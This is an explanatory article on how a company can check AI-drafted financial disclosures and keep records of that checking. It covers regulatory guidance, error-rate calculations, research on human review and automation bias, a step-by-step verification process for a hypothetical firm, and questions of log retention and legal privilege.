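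Most US companies evaluate that control against a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and audit bodies. Its 17 principles include choosing controls over technology and using relevant, good-quality information. To apply these two to a drafting model, a company would have to control who can change the prompt, the model version and the set of files the model receives.

Recent guidance on AI mostly applies these existing duties. Under the SEC chief accountant's December 2026 statement, for example, managers must show that a system is reliable. Ervine (2026), in *AI: Anything You Say Can and Will be Used Against You*, repeats a law firm's similar question for disclosure committees about what testing and validation makes AI output reliable. In a 2024 PCAOB staff update, audit firms say their people remain responsible for work done with generative AI.

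In the UK, the FRC issued guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. A review it published at the same time found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. For financial years starting in 2026, boards following the UK Corporate Governance Code should declare whether their material controls, including those over reporting, worked. None of these documents sets an error rate that would count as reliable, so a company has to work out for itself how well its checks work.

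### How many errors a check leaves

Suppose Larkmere's annual report makes 1,000 claims and 1.5% of them are wrong, about the rate in the investment memos. The company uses a checker that catches 67% of wrong claims and flags 11% of correct ones, much like one of GauntletScore's fast readers.

| | Wrong claims | Right claims |
|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 15 | 985 |
| Flagged | 10 | 108 |
| Passed | 5 | 877 |

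If *p* is the share of claims that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong claims that the checker catches, then each claim has a probability of *p*(1 − *c*) of being wrong and getting through. For *n* claims:

> P(at least one wrong claim gets through) = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With these figures the chance is 99%. A better checker changes it only slowly at first:

| Wrong claims caught | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
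|---|---|---|
| 67% | 5 | 99% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 99.7% | 0.045 | 4% |

The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that the checker misses them independently. Clustered errors would lower these chances but not the average number left. The calculation also assumes that staff correct every wrong claim the checker flags. If they mistakenly dismissed a fifth of those warnings, seven errors would be left instead of five.

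A second checker with the same catch rate would cut the five errors to between one and two if its misses were independent of the first's. Between three and four would remain if the two checkers' errors were as correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured in leading models. If staff reviewed everything that either checker flagged, false alarms could rise to about 205.

A check can be reasonable even if it has a 99% chance of leaving an error. Directors and underwriters have to prove a reasonable investigation, and investors can sue only over material errors. Most wrong claims in a long filing are probably trivial, so the company should check the claims that could matter most more thoroughly. If 50 of Larkmere's 1,000 claims were in that group, the draft would contain an average of 0.75 wrong ones. The checker would leave an average of 0.25, with a 22% chance of leaving at least one.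 Reducing that chance further would depend mainly on people checking those claims.

### How well people review

Human checkers can miss many errors. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026), seven biostatisticians each checked one set of simulated cancer-trial results containing 15 planted errors. They could run programs but not use AI, and had between 15 minutes and an hour. They found 47% of the errors on average, and individual results ranged from 20% to 67%. Only about half of the values they flagged were planted errors. They often missed errors that required recalculating a figure or comparing two tables.

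A system of programmed checks, which used a language model only to recognise differently worded labels, found 99% of the planted errors. The comparison with reviewers favours the software, because Lu and colleagues planted only types of error that its rules covered and gave the reviewers less time than a company would spend on an annual report. But if a person found 47% of the errors the checker missed in Larkmere's 50 important claims, there would still be about a 12% chance that at least one error remained.

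Errors in a good draft are also rare, which makes them harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search pictures for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Help from a machine can make people less careful. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer that warned of most events. Those students missed 41% of the events the computer didn't warn them about, while students without the computer missed 3%. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied 181 recruiters and found that those with a better AI tool put in less effort and made less accurate judgements than those with a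 worse one.

These tasks are old or far removed from disclosure review, and none of the participants was going to sign an annual report. Even so, they suggest a precaution that takes little effort. The five errors left at Larkmere are all in claims that the checker passed, which a trusting reviewer would skim. Someone should therefore read the most important claims against the records before seeing the checker's verdicts.

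False alarms may cause the opposite problem. Hobbs and Hinson claim that reviewers learn to ignore a noisy checker, though they did not test this. Of the 118 warnings Larkmere's checker would raise, only one in twelve would be right. The evidence from finance is mildly reassuring. In a four-week pilot by Guo and colleagues, 24 analysts used FinGround on 1,847 questions about company filings and overrode about 6% of its results each week, with no sign of a trend. But the pilot had no comparison group, and its false-alarm rate was also 6.1%, far below Larkmere's eleven in twelve. The analysts reported 27 errors that FinGround had missed, but that count includes only the errors they noticed.

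A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in a copy of the draft. If they find 14 out of 20, their catch rate is about 70%, though with so few errors it could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. To show with 95% confidence that a process catches at least 99% of errors, the company would have to plant about 300, and the process would have to catch them all. A test that large is practical for software, which can check hundreds of altered copies, but not for people.

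Two people working separately also give a rough estimate of what remains:

> estimated total errors = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If A finds eight errors and B finds six, with four in common, the estimated total is twelve. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. That estimate is probably too low, because both people tend to find the easy errors.

### A sequence that a company could defend

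These results favour a process in which software does the comparisons and people spend their time on what the software can't decide. At Larkmere it might run like this:

| Step | What happens at Larkmere | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the records | Finance, sales and legal list the files that bear on the report, including who owns the customers | Copies, hashes and each department's confirmation |
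| 2. Link every claim | "No customer" points to the full customer list and the rule on common control | A provenance record for each claim |
| 3. Check the numbers | A program recalculates $412.6m and 10.9% from the ledger | Inputs, formula and result |
| 4. Check the words | Software compares the growth of both business lines, and groups related customers | Verdicts, evidence and warnings |
| 5. Search for omissions | The $15.0m contract appears near the top of a ranked list | The list and the decision on each item |
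| 6. Sign off | A named person accepts each important claim and explains each dismissed warning | Name, time and reason |
| 7. Recheck after every edit | A changed sentence goes back to step 2 | Old text, new text and new verdicts |

The first step does the most to prevent Larkmere's worst error. If nobody lists the ownership file, the customer claim can pass all the later checks, and the company will have extensive documentation of checking the wrong thing. The legal and sales teams should suggest records before they see the draft, because people who have read a finished sentence tend to think only of the records it brings to mind.

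The person who signs off a claim should know about it through their job. For the customer claim, that might be the head of sales operations and an accountant who knows the standard. Directors have much less to rely on if one finance manager signs off all 1,000 claims.

People often skip the last step because late changes look harmless. Claude introduced the error in the *Concord* declaration while formatting a reference. At Larkmere, an executive might change "driven mainly by services" to "driven by strong demand for services" the night before filing, which adds an unchecked causal claim. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a checker, once sent out an AI-drafted message without running the checker on it, and the message credited a lawyer with an appeal he had only written about. Software should therefore start the recheck automatically. Before filing, the company should also compare the hash of the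 final document with that of the approved version.

Reviewing 118 warnings at ten minutes each would take about 20 hours. Larkmere would have time for that before an annual report, but not before an earnings release due the next morning. For the release, it could reuse claims it has already checked and hold back any new sentence it has no time to verify.

### The log as evidence

The right-hand column of that table is a log that investors, regulators or prosecutors may later read. Under a Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026, federal prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its people and its AI did, including any warnings. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo creates no new legal duty and doesn't prescribe how to keep records.

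A good log could be a director's or underwriter's best evidence of a reasonable investigation. They have to prove the due diligence defence themselves, perhaps three years later, when nobody remembers who checked a sentence. An entry might show that an underwriter asked whether any large customers were related, received a signed answer from the sales team and tested it against a register of company owners. If the answer turned out to be wrong, the underwriter could still use the entry to show the court what was checked.

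The log can also prove that someone ignored a warning. If the assistant controller dismissed the alert about the two buyers, the log would contain the alert, the time and the reason. If it also showed that the controller cleared all 118 warnings in nine minutes, it would be hard to argue that anyone had read them.

The company's interests therefore differ from its directors'. Larkmere has no due diligence defence under Section 11, so a log of careful checking would not protect it from that claim, and a log of ignored warnings could help investors add a claim for fraud. Keeping as few records as possible would still be a mistake, though Larkmere's lawyers might be tempted to do so. SEC rules require the company to keep evidence supporting its yearly assessment of internal control. It would also want the log if investors accused it of recklessness, because records of an honest check that failed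 point to carelessness at most.

A better way to reduce the danger is to raise fewer bad warnings. The company can tune a checker that is too noisy on old filings and record why it chose the new setting. It can also require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a warning about an important claim.

### Retention and privilege

Five years is a sensible minimum for keeping the log, because investors can sue under Section 11 up to three years after an offering and under Rule 10b-5 up to five years after a violation. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records even if its normal policy is to delete them. If it then loses electronic records through carelessness, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company.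 Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

Some companies have zero data retention contracts, under which the model's supplier does not store prompts or outputs. Robinson reports that the Justice Department memo mentions this arrangement by name. Larkmere has a good reason to want it, because it protects confidential results before publication. But Larkmere then has to save its own copy of the prompt, the files the model received, the output and the model version. It can't count on running the model again later, because suppliers change and retire models.

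Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, probably wouldn't let Larkmere keep most of the log from investors, because checking revenue against a ledger is ordinary business even if a lawyer is copied in. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. A company could argue that privilege should cover a model's work done at a lawyer's direction, as it can cover the work of an accountant who helps the lawyer understand the client's books. That argument is stronger for a question about whether an omission is material than for a check of the 10.9% figure.

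Privilege would also defeat one purpose of the log, which is to help directors prove they made a reasonable investigation. A director who relies on the log generally can't withhold the parts that look bad. Larkmere should write the factual log assuming investors will read it, and keep its lawyers' advice in a separate file. When a reviewer asks a lawyer whether the end of the $15.0m contract is material, the log can record that the reviewer asked, who decided and what the company then disclosed, without repeating the advice.
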